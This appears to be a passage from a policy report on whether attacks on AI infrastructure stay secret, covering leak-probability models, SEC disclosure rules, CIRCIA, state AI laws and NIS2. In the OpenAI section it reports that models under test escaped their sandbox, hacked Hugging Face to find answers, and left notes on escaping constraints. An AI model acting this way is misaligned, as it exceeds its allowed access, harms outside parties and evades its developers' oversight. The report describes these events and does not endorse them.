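Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, insisted that people had misunderstood the policy. In remarks quoted by Alta Grove, he said that core customers still received pictures of the region straight away and that the delay concerned publication. The hold therefore keeps damage hidden from the public while governments and other favoured clients can still see it. This is close to ideal for a government that wants to avoid public pressure to retaliate. But that government has no such influence over Chinese satellites, and the other side can publish whatever it likes. Iran published pictures because it wanted credit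 for its strikes, whereas a covert attacker would have every reason to withhold its own.

### How long a group of people can keep a secret

The exposure formula for companies, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, also applies to people, with *N* as the number who know a secret and *p* as each one's chance of revealing it in a given year. The best-known attempt to estimate *p* is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (*PLOS ONE*, 2016), in which the physicist David Robert Grimes tested whether large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could stay secret. He used three real cases: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI. He estimated *p* from the number of people involved in each case and the years before exposure.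 The estimate most favourable to the conspirators was about 4 in a million per person per year.

The original paper contained a mathematical mistake. When Grimes let the number of conspirators shrink as they died, his formula gave a falling probability that the secret had ever come out. That probability cannot fall over time, because a leak cannot be undone. He published a correction the same year. The mistake does not affect the simple version above, where *N* stays constant.

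Critics also attacked his inputs, which is a more damaging objection. For PRISM he assumed about 30,000 people, roughly the whole staff of the NSA, and six years of secrecy, or one leak in 180,000 person-years. But most of those employees presumably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 1,000 knew, the same leak implies a *p* of 1 in 6,000, which is 30 times higher. His estimate also errs in the other direction, because the three conspiracies he used all came to light. Including those that stayed secret would lower the estimate, but nobody can count them.

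The table applies the formula to groups of different sizes. The first column of results uses Grimes's low value, which is 1 in 250,000.

| People who know | *p* = 1 in 250,000 | *p* = 1 in 5,000 | *p* = 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% a year | 1% a year | 10% a year |
| 500 | 0.2% a year | 10% a year | 63% a year |
| 5,000 | 2% a year | 63% a year | almost certain |

With 500 people, then, the secret might last for centuries, or it might be more likely than not to come out within a year. Past leaks from AI companies can narrow this range somewhat.

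### Two secrets at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but OpenAI decided not to report the breach to the authorities. *The New York Times* made the details public on 4 July 2024, citing people who knew about the incident. A former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had alluded to it on a podcast a month earlier.

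OpenAI had about 500 employees at the time of the meeting. If they all knew, and the first real leak came after 15 months, that is one leak in about 625 person-years, or a *p* of roughly 1 in 600. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single leak. Under the model's assumptions, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 200. But even the low end is about 20 times Grimes's figure.

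The case has the same flaw as his. It is known only because somebody talked. If OpenAI had ten secrets of this kind and the other nine stayed secret, the true rate would be nearer 1 in 6,000. There is some evidence that its employees can stay silent when the company gives them reason to. For years OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The arrangement became public only in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported it. Given this evidence, a *p* between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500 seems fair. A secret known to 500 employees would then have a 10% to 63% chance of exposure each year.

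Fifteen months is also a long time in this field. During that period OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, and reporters questioned everyone at the company they could reach, yet none of them reported the breach. A saboteur who wants to delay a rival by six months may not care if newspapers report the attack a year later.

In the second case, the victim reported the attack first. In July 2026, two OpenAI models that the company was testing on a cybersecurity problem broke out of their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and datasets, to find the answers. Hugging Face published an account of the intrusion and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. According to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), OpenAI apparently did not know until then, about a week after the intrusion, that its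 own models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

Within a week, employees were telling journalists about other incidents. One told *TIME* that related things had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes in the company's infrastructure on how to escape internal constraints, apparently for later versions of itself. None of this was public before Hugging Face published.

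The simple model fits this case poorly because it treats each person's chance of talking as fixed and independent of everyone else's. At OpenAI, people seem to have talked because the subject was already in the news. Reporters knew what to ask, and an employee who confirmed something partly public took less of a risk than the first one to speak. If leaks generally work this way, a secret can last for a long time and then come out within days, and any small disclosure about an attack makes the remaining secrets more likely to leak.

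CNAS reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm somebody else than incidents confined to their own systems. Hugging Face was an outside victim with its own reasons to publish. If an intruder spoiled a training run at OpenAI, there would be no outside victim to disclose it.

The people who know who carried out an attack are not the same people who know about the damage. Hundreds of the victim's employees may know about the damage, and most of them risk losing a job or some shares if they talk. The attackers may be 50 intelligence officers who would go to prison, or worse. If *p* is 1 in 250,000, their secret has a 0.02% chance of leaking in a year. Grimes's low value may be about right for these officers, even if it is far too low for a technology company.

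### Victims and security firms that publish

Victims occasionally disclose attacks voluntarily. On 12 January 2010 Google announced that intruders operating from China had broken into its systems the month before and stolen intellectual property. Google said the intruders had also tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and that the same campaign had targeted at least 20 other large companies. Adobe acknowledged an attack the same day, but most of the others said nothing. The public learned a year later that the bank Morgan Stanley was also a victim, and only because hackers had stolen and published a security contractor's emails, which named the bank.

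Google had less to lose than the other companies. In the same announcement, it said it would stop censoring its Chinese search results even if that meant closing its business there, so it no longer had much reason to keep Beijing happy. Companies that still hoped to sell in China had little to gain by going public too. Even so, Google traced the attack to China without directly accusing the Chinese government.

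Security firms have a reason to publish, because a report on a skilled attacker advertises the firm that caught it. Publication also lets other organisations search their networks for the same tools, and a firm that waits may see a competitor publish first. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American company that investigates breaches, identified a unit of the Chinese army in Shanghai as the source of attacks on 141 organisations. The US government first charged members of the unit the following year. In December 2020 FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, was investigating a breach of its own network when it found that the intruders had entered through an update to widely used SolarWinds software. Its announcement exposed a Russian espionage operation inside several US government departments, which had not noticed it. An antivirus company was also the first to report Stuxnet, the best-known case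 of computer sabotage by a state.

Victims often learn of a breach from someone else. Mandiant's annual report *M-Trends 2025* found that 57% of the organisations whose breaches Mandiant investigated in 2024 first heard of the intrusion from outside, in some cases from the attackers' own ransom notes. The figure covers breaches in general, most of which involve theft or extortion. Thieves have to move data out through other people's networks, where someone may notice it. Outsiders would probably detect fewer attacks that alter a training run, because the saboteur removes no data and may never touch another company's machines.

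Security firms don't publish everything. Contracts usually bind them to keep a client's name secret, and Mandiant did not name most of the 141 organisations. They may also protect a friendly government. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* reported that a hacking campaign Google had exposed was a counter-terrorism operation by a Western government. Google had published the software flaws, which forced the operation to stop, but had not said who was using them or against whom. A security firm in the attacker's own country, or an allied one, might likewise reveal that an AI project had been sabotaged, and how, without naming the attacker.

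Criminals also publish information to make money. On 23 August 2026 the extortion group ShinyHunters named CyrusOne as a victim and demanded $13 million. CyrusOne runs about 50 data centres, and its customers include Microsoft and Meta. The group claimed to have floor plans, electrical diagrams, records of who holds which keys, and contracts showing which customer occupies which site. When TechRadar published *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider* three days later, CyrusOne had not commented and the group had released no samples to prove its claim. Documents like these would help anyone planning to damage a building. The publicity could also help a state hide its role in an attack, because most people would blame the gang if a data centre failed soon after the gang had boasted of breaking in.

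## When a company must tell its investors

Federal securities law requires companies whose shares trade on an American exchange to tell investors about certain important events, while employees, security firms and criminals can choose whether to reveal an attack. Listed companies own most frontier compute, so this duty could make attacks harder to keep secret, but it doesn't cover every attack. It depends on how large the loss is relative to the company's size, and fewer reporting rules apply to a bombing than to a hack.

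### What makes a fact material

Most American disclosure duties apply only to material facts. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a Supreme Court decision, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In other words, the fact would likely have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to investors.

Shareholders in the case complained that the documents they voted on in a takeover had left out facts. A lower court had asked whether a shareholder *might* consider the missing facts important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too easy to meet and feared that nervous managers would bury shareholders in trivia. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, still relies on the decision. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) cited it when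 he asked the public in January how to cut back what companies must report.

Many important facts are uncertain when a company first learns of them. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company called Basic had publicly denied that it was negotiating a merger when it was. Shareholders who sold after the denials missed the higher price that the buyer later paid. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude. The court did not turn this into a formula, but expected loss is a reasonable approximation:

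expected loss = probability × magnitude

Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that an intruder has ruined a training run worth $2 billion. The expected loss is $400 million, which could be material for a small company even though the run is probably fine.

In the same decision, the court noted that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. Basic was sued because it had issued denials.

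Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an error below 5% of profit is probably immaterial. SEC staff accepted this as a first step in 1999, but warned that a smaller error can still be material because of its nature, for example if it affects a part of the business that investors consider especially important. Their guidance concerns errors in accounts, though lawyers also use it for other questions.

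### Form 8-K and the four-day deadline

Listed companies report certain major events promptly on Form 8-K. The SEC (2023) added Item 1.05 to the form for cybersecurity incidents. A company that decides an incident is material must file a description of its nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material effects, within four business days. The law firm Loeb & Loeb notes a narrow exception for national security and public safety.

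The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be long after it discovers the incident. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", but the rule sets no number of days. If a company detects an intruder on a Monday, investigates for eleven days and concludes on the second Friday that the incident is material, its filing is due the following Thursday. If the investigation genuinely needs two months, the rule doesn't require the company to tell investors anything during that time. If the filing lacks details, the company must amend it within four business days of obtaining them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*.

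A company can also report an incident voluntarily under Item 8.01, which covers "other events". In May 2024, SEC staff asked companies to use it for incidents that were immaterial or that they were still assessing. According to Debevoise (2025), another law firm, if the company later finds the incident material, it must file again under Item 1.05 within four business days. The firm adds that if the incident is obviously huge, the company should use Item 1.05 from the start, even before it knows the full extent.

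Of the three secrets, a proper filing reveals the fact of the incident and usually its cause, because "unauthorised access" clearly describes something other than a power cut. The author can stay secret because Item 1.05 does not require the company to identify the attacker.

Item 1.05 covers information systems that a company owns *or uses*, so renting chips does not exempt a developer. But if an intruder quietly corrupted an OpenAI training run on Oracle's hardware, Oracle could reasonably call the incident immaterial, since it would lose neither chips nor rent. OpenAI would bear the whole loss, but the rule does not apply to it because it has no publicly traded shares. Neither company would therefore have to tell the public about this kind of quiet sabotage, which is on the lower rungs of MAIM, even if both knew exactly what had happened.

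### Attempts to repeal the rule

DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) reports that five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC on 22 May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. One of their main objections was that public disclosure of an incident conflicts with confidential reporting to the government, which is meant to warn other potential victims while the attack is still going on. They also argued that criminals use the rule for extortion, citing a November 2023 case in which the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the gang's attack. The rule had not yet taken effect, so the complaint had no legal force, but it showed that attackers can use a disclosure duty to threaten their victims.

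The same groups tried again in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). According to Gharia (2026), they asked the SEC on 10 April to drop Item 1.05 or narrow it substantially. They pointed out that companies could still use Item 8.01 and would still be bound by Regulation FD, which stops them from giving material news to favoured investors and analysts before everyone else. Neither is much of a substitute, because Item 8.01 is optional and a company can comply with Regulation FD by telling no investor anything.

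By early December 2026 the SEC had not changed the rule. Everything-PR's *Data Breach Disclosure Tracker* (2026), updated on 5 December, describes Item 1.05 and its four-day deadline as current law. The SEC's spring agenda, as summarised by Ropes & Gray (2026), lists no proposal on cyber incidents, but it includes a broad plan to rationalise disclosure that could easily cover them. A November proposal from the SEC, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), deals with executives' pay. Still, the commission clearly favours deregulation, and Item 1.05 may not last.

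### Why a bomb triggers fewer rules than a hack

Form 8-K has an item for serious safety violations at mines. It has none for fires, explosions or missile strikes.

It is unclear whether Item 1.05 covers physical attacks. The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" information systems that endangers, among other things, their availability, and its definition of those systems mentions physical infrastructure. A drone strike on a server hall arguably meets this definition. But the SEC wrote the rule with hackers in mind, and a company that wanted to stay quiet could reasonably argue that a bombing is not a cybersecurity incident.

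Item 2.01 comes closer, because it covers the purchase or disposal of a significant amount of assets, and the form's instructions count "destruction" as a disposal. The threshold is usually 10% of the company's total assets, as valued in its accounts. Amazon had total assets of roughly $800 billion at the end of 2025, so an attacker would have to destroy about $80 billion of property to trigger it. No single campus is worth that much. For a specialist company with $40 billion in assets, the threshold is $4 billion, and one large fire could destroy that much property.

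Item 2.06 requires a company to file within four business days of concluding that it must record a material impairment, which is a charge taken when an asset is worth less than the accounts show. If the company reaches that conclusion while preparing its next regular report, it can wait and disclose the charge there.

That report may be months away. Large companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file their quarterly report, and 60 days after the end of the year to file the annual one. If a data hall burns down on 1 October, the annual report covering it is due around 1 March, five months later. Management must then explain events that materially affected the results, and a company would struggle to write off billions of dollars of equipment without mentioning a fire. The explanation can still be hard to find. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore,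 2025) studied companies hit by ransomware and found that the relevant passages were often scattered through long documents full of legal language.

The wait could get longer, because on 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, according to Ropes & Gray. This was still a proposal on 24 November, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). Under it, a company could leave a fire on 1 July out of its formal reports until the following March. That eight-month wait would be longer than the six-month delay that Delaney's attacker hopes to cause. But many companies would probably keep reporting quarterly. After Britain dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014, fewer than 10% of companies had stopped by the end of 2015, according to Ropes & Gray.

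Stock exchange rules do cover physical attacks, because both the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq expect companies to release material news promptly, whatever caused it. But the exchanges tolerate some delay for matters a company can keep confidential, and shareholders generally can't sue a company for breaking an exchange rule.

### Half-truths and share sales

Suppose none of these rules applies and the company decides to say nothing. It then has to be careful about everything else it says.

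The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids material falsehoods in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they omit. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that shareholders cannot sue under this part of the rule over pure silence. A company may therefore keep quiet about a destroyed data hall, but it can't tell analysts that its expansion is on schedule if the destruction has delayed it by six months.

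Companies can also get into trouble over the risks they list in their annual reports. Many of these lists mention attacks. Amazon's has for years included fire, power loss, acts of war or terrorism, and physical and electronic break-ins among the events that could damage its systems. Once such an event has happened and is material, describing it only as something that *could* happen may be misleading. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies over how they had described intrusions connected with the Russian operation against SolarWinds. One of them, Unisys, had called the risk hypothetical although it knew that intruders had taken gigabytes of its data. It paid $4 million, a fine small enough that a large company might accept it to keep an attack secret.

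Enforcement has since weakened further. The SEC had also sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, alleging that they misled investors about the company's weaknesses, but it dropped the case in late 2025 (Fenwick, *Securities Law Update*, 2025). Shareholders can still bring their own suits.

Insider-trading law puts pressure on executives who know of a material attack, because they can't trade the company's shares until the news is public. The company also can't issue new shares or buy back old ones while it holds a material secret. A company with plenty of cash can wait, but one that sells new bonds every few months to pay for chips could run out of money if it keeps the attack secret.

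### The same loss at Amazon and CoreWeave

The table compares what an attack that destroyed $3 billion of AI hardware would mean for Amazon and for CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company that supplies OpenAI. It uses their results for 2025, the last full year.

| | Amazon | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $717 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 0.4% | 58% |
| Net result | $78 billion profit | $1.2 billion loss |
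| The $3 billion compared with that result | two weeks of profit | about 2.5 times the year's loss |

Amazon could plausibly judge the loss immaterial because it is below 4% of annual profit, under the accountants' 5% threshold. Amazon spent roughly $130 billion on property and equipment in 2025. At that rate, it could replace everything it lost with about eight days of spending, if it could get the chips.

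CoreWeave has no such option. Early in 2026 it forecast revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion for the year, and the loss is about a quarter of even that larger figure. CoreWeave also depends on very few customers. According to its 2025 prospectus, Microsoft alone provided 62% of its revenue in 2024. A reasonable investor would want to know that a large part of the machines serving such a customer had been destroyed. If hackers caused the damage, CoreWeave would have to file under Item 1.05. If a bomb caused it, the loss might fall short of the 10% threshold in Item 2.01, but CoreWeave borrows so often that it would almost certainly sell securities before its next quarterly report.

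For Amazon, $3 billion is more likely to be material than the percentages suggest. Its cloud business earned about $46 billion of operating profit in 2025, more than half the company's total, and $3 billion is between 6% and 7% of the cloud profit. Investors also watch this business more closely than any other part of Amazon, which is the kind of consideration SEC staff had in mind when they warned against relying on a 5% threshold.

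The cause of the damage also affects whether it is material, because a state that has burned down one data centre may burn down another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Amazon's security staff think there is a 10% chance that the attack begins a campaign that would cost the company $50 billion. Under the test from *Basic*, that adds an expected loss of $5 billion, which is more than the loss from the fire itself. A fire that is immaterial while Amazon believes it was an accident could therefore become material once Amazon learns it was sabotage. This gives a company a motive not to investigate the cause too closely. A saboteur who makes the damage look accidental also weakens the victim's duty to report it.

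### Listed companies, private companies and companies about to list

The five companies that own most AI computing power must all file Form 8-K, as must CoreWeave and Nvidia. But all of them except CoreWeave are so large that they could lose a data hall, or in some cases a whole campus, without a clearly material effect. An attack would be most material to the model developers, but the most important independent ones have been private.

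OpenAI was still private in late 2026, and outsiders know its revenue mainly from press reports and its own announcements. Vantage, which owns some of the Stargate buildings, is also private. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, filed for a listing that year.

The ban on fraud also covers sales of private companies' shares, so OpenAI could not legally raise money while hiding a ruined training run from the buyers. But those investors sign confidentiality agreements, and they have a financial reason to honor them, since publicity would reduce the value of their new shares. A few dozen funds might learn of an attack that the public never hears about, and none would have a legal duty to disclose it.

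Some AI developers are partly owned by listed companies. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in 2025 and includes a share of OpenAI's results in its own. Amazon recorded $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains in one quarter of 2025 because its stake in Anthropic had risen in value. A disaster at either developer could therefore appear in a listed company's accounts, but only as a smaller gain or a larger loss, and probably some months later.

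Going public makes secrecy much harder, especially during the offering itself. The prospectus must contain the material facts that the law requires, and buyers can sue over an omission without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. If somebody sabotaged Anthropic's main training run a month before its shares went on sale, Anthropic would have to describe the damage, postpone the sale or take a serious legal risk. An attacker who wanted publicity could time the sabotage for that month. A company can submit a draft prospectus to the SEC confidentially, but it must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

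Foreign companies with American listings have looser duties. The data vendor sec-api.io explains in *Cybersecurity Incidents* that they use a different document, Form 6-K, for news they publish by choice or because other rules require it. A Chinese company listed in New York could therefore stay silent there about an attack it had no duty to disclose at home.

In January 2024 Microsoft, a large owner of AI infrastructure, discovered that intruders had read the email of some of its senior executives. A week later it filed under Item 1.05, although it said that the incident had not materially affected its operations. The text of the filing referred to a "nation-state associated threat actor". Microsoft named the group in a blog post as Midnight Blizzard, which is sponsored by the Russian state. The law did not require Microsoft to accuse anyone, and it decided to do so separately from its duty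 to investors.

### How often companies stay silent

There is good evidence that companies used to hide their worst attacks. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. A company's share price fell by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack came to light, compared with about 0.7% for an attack the company disclosed itself. They concluded that managers tend to reveal milder attacks and withhold severe ones. They also estimated that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

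The difference in share prices probably exaggerates the difference in severity. Investors who discover that managers concealed an attack may sell because they no longer trust the managers. The sample also leaves out every attack that nobody discovered, and those may be milder or worse than those it includes. The data come from before 2023, when companies had much more freedom to keep attacks secret.

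Clearer duties seem to change behaviour. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in cases where companies had withheld an attack. It was less common where state law plainly required managers to report than where disclosure depended on their judgement. Item 1.05 falls between the two because it sets a firm deadline but lets the company decide whether the incident is material.

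Few companies have filed under Item 1.05. *Cyber Disclosure* (2025), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, reports a count by Debevoise of 26 companies that had done so by 11 February 2025, about 14 months after the rule took effect. After the staff statement of May 2024, 28 companies used the voluntary Item 8.01 instead. The data vendor edgar.tools counted 15 filings in the first quarter of 2024, then two or three incidents a month through 2026. At that rate, about 30 of the several thousand companies subject to the rule report a material incident each year, which is well under 1%.

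Material incidents may really be that rare, since a company with revenue in the billions can survive a good deal of hacking without a serious effect on its results. But the figures would look much the same if many companies were deciding that their incidents were not material to avoid disclosing them. Outsiders also can't easily check whether companies meet the deadline. By edgar.tools's count, only 12 of 71 filings gave the date on which the company decided the incident was material, and 9 of those 12 met the four-day limit. For the other 59, readers cannot tell when the four days began.

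Companies have a financial reason to hesitate to disclose an attack. Share prices fell over the next five trading days after 41 of the 61 filings for which edgar.tools had price data, and the median change was −2.4%.

Only one of the 71 filings named a specific attacker. In it, Hewlett Packard Enterprise wrote in January 2024 that it believed Midnight Blizzard had got into its email. Other companies generally used phrases such as "unauthorised third party". They often don't know who attacked them, and the rule gives them no reason to identify the attacker. Naming the wrong government could also harm them.

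### Stryker, March 2026

The Michigan-based medical technology company Stryker suffered a cyberattack on 11 March 2026, eleven days after the war between the United States, Israel and Iran began. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a wiper attack, which destroys data instead of stealing it or holding it for ransom. The attackers abused Microsoft Intune, a tool that companies use to manage employees' computers and phones remotely, to wipe thousands of devices. The attack disrupted Stryker's manufacturing, ordering and shipping. Handala, an Iran-backed group, claimed responsibility. According to Knobbe Martens' *Stryker Provides Update After Cyberattack*, the group claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 devices in 79 countries, though attackers have an incentive to exaggerate such numbers.

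Stryker told investors the same day in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which described a cybersecurity incident that had disrupted the company's Microsoft systems around the world. Stryker said it had found no sign of ransomware or malware and did not know when it would fully restore its systems. It had not yet decided whether the incident was material, so it filed under the voluntary Item 8.01, as SEC staff had asked companies to do in such cases. It did not mention Iran, Handala or any other attacker.

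By then, the filing added little to what was already known. Employees around the world could not work and had gone home. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026), timestamped 7:16 p.m. UTC that day, drew on an internal memo and a person familiar with the matter. It already reported Handala's claim and noted that neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed that an Iranian group was responsible. The disruption was so large that staff and reporters would have exposed the attack even without the Form 8-K requirement.

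The company's filings were more useful for measuring the damage. Stryker issued further reports on 12 and 23 March, and later disclosed that the attack had materially affected its first-quarter earnings. Without a duty to publish results, it could have kept describing the restoration as steady progress, as it did on 19 March in its *Customer Updates* (2026), and outsiders would have had to guess the cost.

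Stryker remained careful about attributing the attack even after the American government had acted. It thanked the government for seizing internet domains linked to the "purported threat actors", according to Knobbe Martens. Handala, however, wanted credit for the attack. If the same people had wiped the same devices and kept quiet, Stryker's investors would still have learned of an attack on the first day, but nothing in that day's filing would have pointed to Iran.

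## Reports to governments, and government power to keep companies silent

A company that discovers an attack can tell its government without telling the public. From then on, officials largely decide whether the attack stays secret. While the company worries mostly about its customers and share price, officials may want to publicize the attack so that other possible victims can protect themselves, or keep it secret briefly while they work out who was responsible.

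This kind of secrecy protects the attacker from public anger, but it helps less than it seems to, because the government best placed to retaliate already knows about the attack.

OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the authorities because it was free to do so. Newer laws in America and Europe would limit that freedom.

### The American law on critical infrastructure

The main American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), doesn't bind companies yet. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which will receive the reports, proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish them. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now only federal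 civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect what they submit from disclosure.

Once the rule takes effect, a company will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident, starting when it reasonably believes the incident happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The deadline for telling investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K depends instead on when the company decides that the incident is material, which can take weeks. CISA could therefore learn of an intrusion weeks before shareholders do.

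Unlike Item 1.05, CIRCIA also requires a company to identify, where possible, whoever it reasonably believes was responsible for the attack. The US government could therefore have the suspected attacker's identity on file while the company's public filings mention only an "unauthorised third party".

The Act exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests, but CISA must pass each one to other relevant federal agencies within 24 hours, so a fair number of officials will know its contents. Hackers may also obtain the reports. In January 2024, intruders broke into CISA's systems, including one that held security assessments of chemical plants.

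CISA's 2024 proposal would cover roughly 300,000 organisations, including most companies in critical sectors that are too big to count as small businesses. It would apply whether or not a company's shares are publicly traded, so OpenAI would probably have to report a sabotaged training run that it need not disclose to investors. The final rule may be narrower. Many comments on the proposal asked for a smaller scope and less paperwork, and Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, expected changes after another round of public meetings in June.

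Sabotage by foreign hackers easily fits the proposed definition, which includes a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems. A corrupted training run is a loss of integrity. But if the developer blames its own researchers for the disappointing model, it doesn't believe there was an incident, so the 72-hour reporting period doesn't start.

It is less clear whether a bombing counts as an incident. The Act defines an incident as an event that actually jeopardises an information system, or the information on it, without lawful authority, and a bomb could certainly do that. The proposal adds that the cause doesn't matter, but its examples are all digital, such as ransomware and the compromise of a cloud provider. Lawyers could argue either side, but the answer would hardly matter in practice because the fire department would tell the FBI about a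 bombed data centre.

### California, New York and the European Union

The table shows how CIRCIA and three other laws apply to two attacks by a foreign state. In the first, hackers secretly ruin a training run. In the second, a bomb destroys a server hall.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Ruined training run | Bombed server hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (final rule pending) | CISA | 72 hours | Yes, if the company recognises it | Unclear |
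| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Only if it leads to death or injury | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Only if it leads to death or injury | Probably not |
| EU's NIS2 directive | National cybersecurity authority | 24 hours for a first warning | Usually, for a cloud company | Yes, if the company sells computing to others |

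The two state laws apply to developers of the most powerful AI models, not to the owners of the buildings. Legislators wrote them mainly because they were concerned about what a model might do to other people. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) if somebody dies or is injured as a result. The developer must also report harm from certain catastrophic risks, a loss of control over a model that hurts people, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

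A developer would have to tell California if foreign hackers altered the weights of a model that a hospital relied on and a patient died, but OpenAI would not have to report an attack that delayed its next model by six months and hurt nobody. A bomb that killed ten technicians would probably also fall outside California's definition of a reportable incident, because nobody would have tampered with the weights and no model would have caused the deaths. New York's law follows California's definition closely. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries.

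NIS2 is much broader. It covers cloud companies and data centre operators, and it takes an all-hazards approach, so fires, power failures and break-ins count as well as hacking. An incident is any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services that depend on it. Cloud and data centre companies must report any incident that causes a direct loss of more than €500,000, and a single rack of modern AI chips costs several times that.

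The first warning must state whether the company suspects a malicious act, so a European government could learn of that suspicion within a day. The directive doesn't require the company to name the attacker. A fuller report follows within 72 hours and a final one within a month.

NIS2 protects secrecy less than the American laws do. Where appropriate, a company must also tell customers whose service the incident is likely to affect. The authority can inform the public, or order the company to do so, if it thinks this is in the public interest. If the incident affects other member states, the authority must tell them too, and some may be less willing to keep it secret. One large gap is that NIS2's rules for data centre services don't apply to a company that runs a data centre purely for its own use, so a developer that trained models in its own data centre might not have to report incidents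 there.

### The Attorney General's delay

The American government's clearest power to postpone publication is in Item 1.05. The Attorney General can let a company delay its filing if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days from the date the filing was due, and the Attorney General can add another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, on national security grounds only. Beyond those 120 days, the SEC can grant more time by special order.

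Under its guidelines (2023), the Department of Justice considers whether disclosing an incident would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself was. It expects that companies can usually describe an attack safely in general terms. The exceptions it gives include attacks that used a software flaw nobody can yet fix, attacks on systems holding sensitive government information, and attacks where the company is still repairing critical infrastructure and the intruder doesn't know they have been detected. Government agencies can also ask for a delay, for example to protect a confidential source or an operation against the hackers.

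The Attorney General must act within four business days of the company's decision that the incident is material, so the guidelines advise companies to approach the FBI well before making that decision. Hogan Lovells' *Agencies issue guidance on delayed SEC reporting of material cybersecurity incidents* notes that requests for a delay must be in writing. Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, concluded in *Department of Justice material cybersecurity incident delay determination guidelines* that the delay would be unavailable in most incidents.

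The guidelines don't list avoiding a diplomatic crisis as a reason. A determined administration could probably get around this, because the guidelines don't have the force of law and the department alone decides what counts as a substantial risk. An official could argue in good faith that public pressure for retaliation against China would be such a risk.

The greater weakness is that the delay allows a company to stay silent but does not require it to. Under the guidelines, an agency that wants a delay should find out whether the company would agree. The delay also does not bind the company's customers or anyone else who has noticed the attack.

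The best-known example is AT&T. On 19 April 2024 the company learned that a hacker claimed to have copied its call logs. The stolen files recorded which numbers nearly all of its mobile customers had called or texted during six months of 2022, but not what they said. The Justice Department approved a delay on 9 May and another on 5 June. AT&T publicly disclosed the theft to investors on 12 July, 84 days after learning of the hacker's claim and 64 days after the first approval.

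Senator Charles Grassley wrote to AT&T that the breach had put the data of more than 90 million people at risk, potentially including records from federal agencies. Call records of government officials would fit the department's exception for sensitive information, but in its filing AT&T gave no reason for the delays. The company said it was helping the police and that they had caught at least one person.

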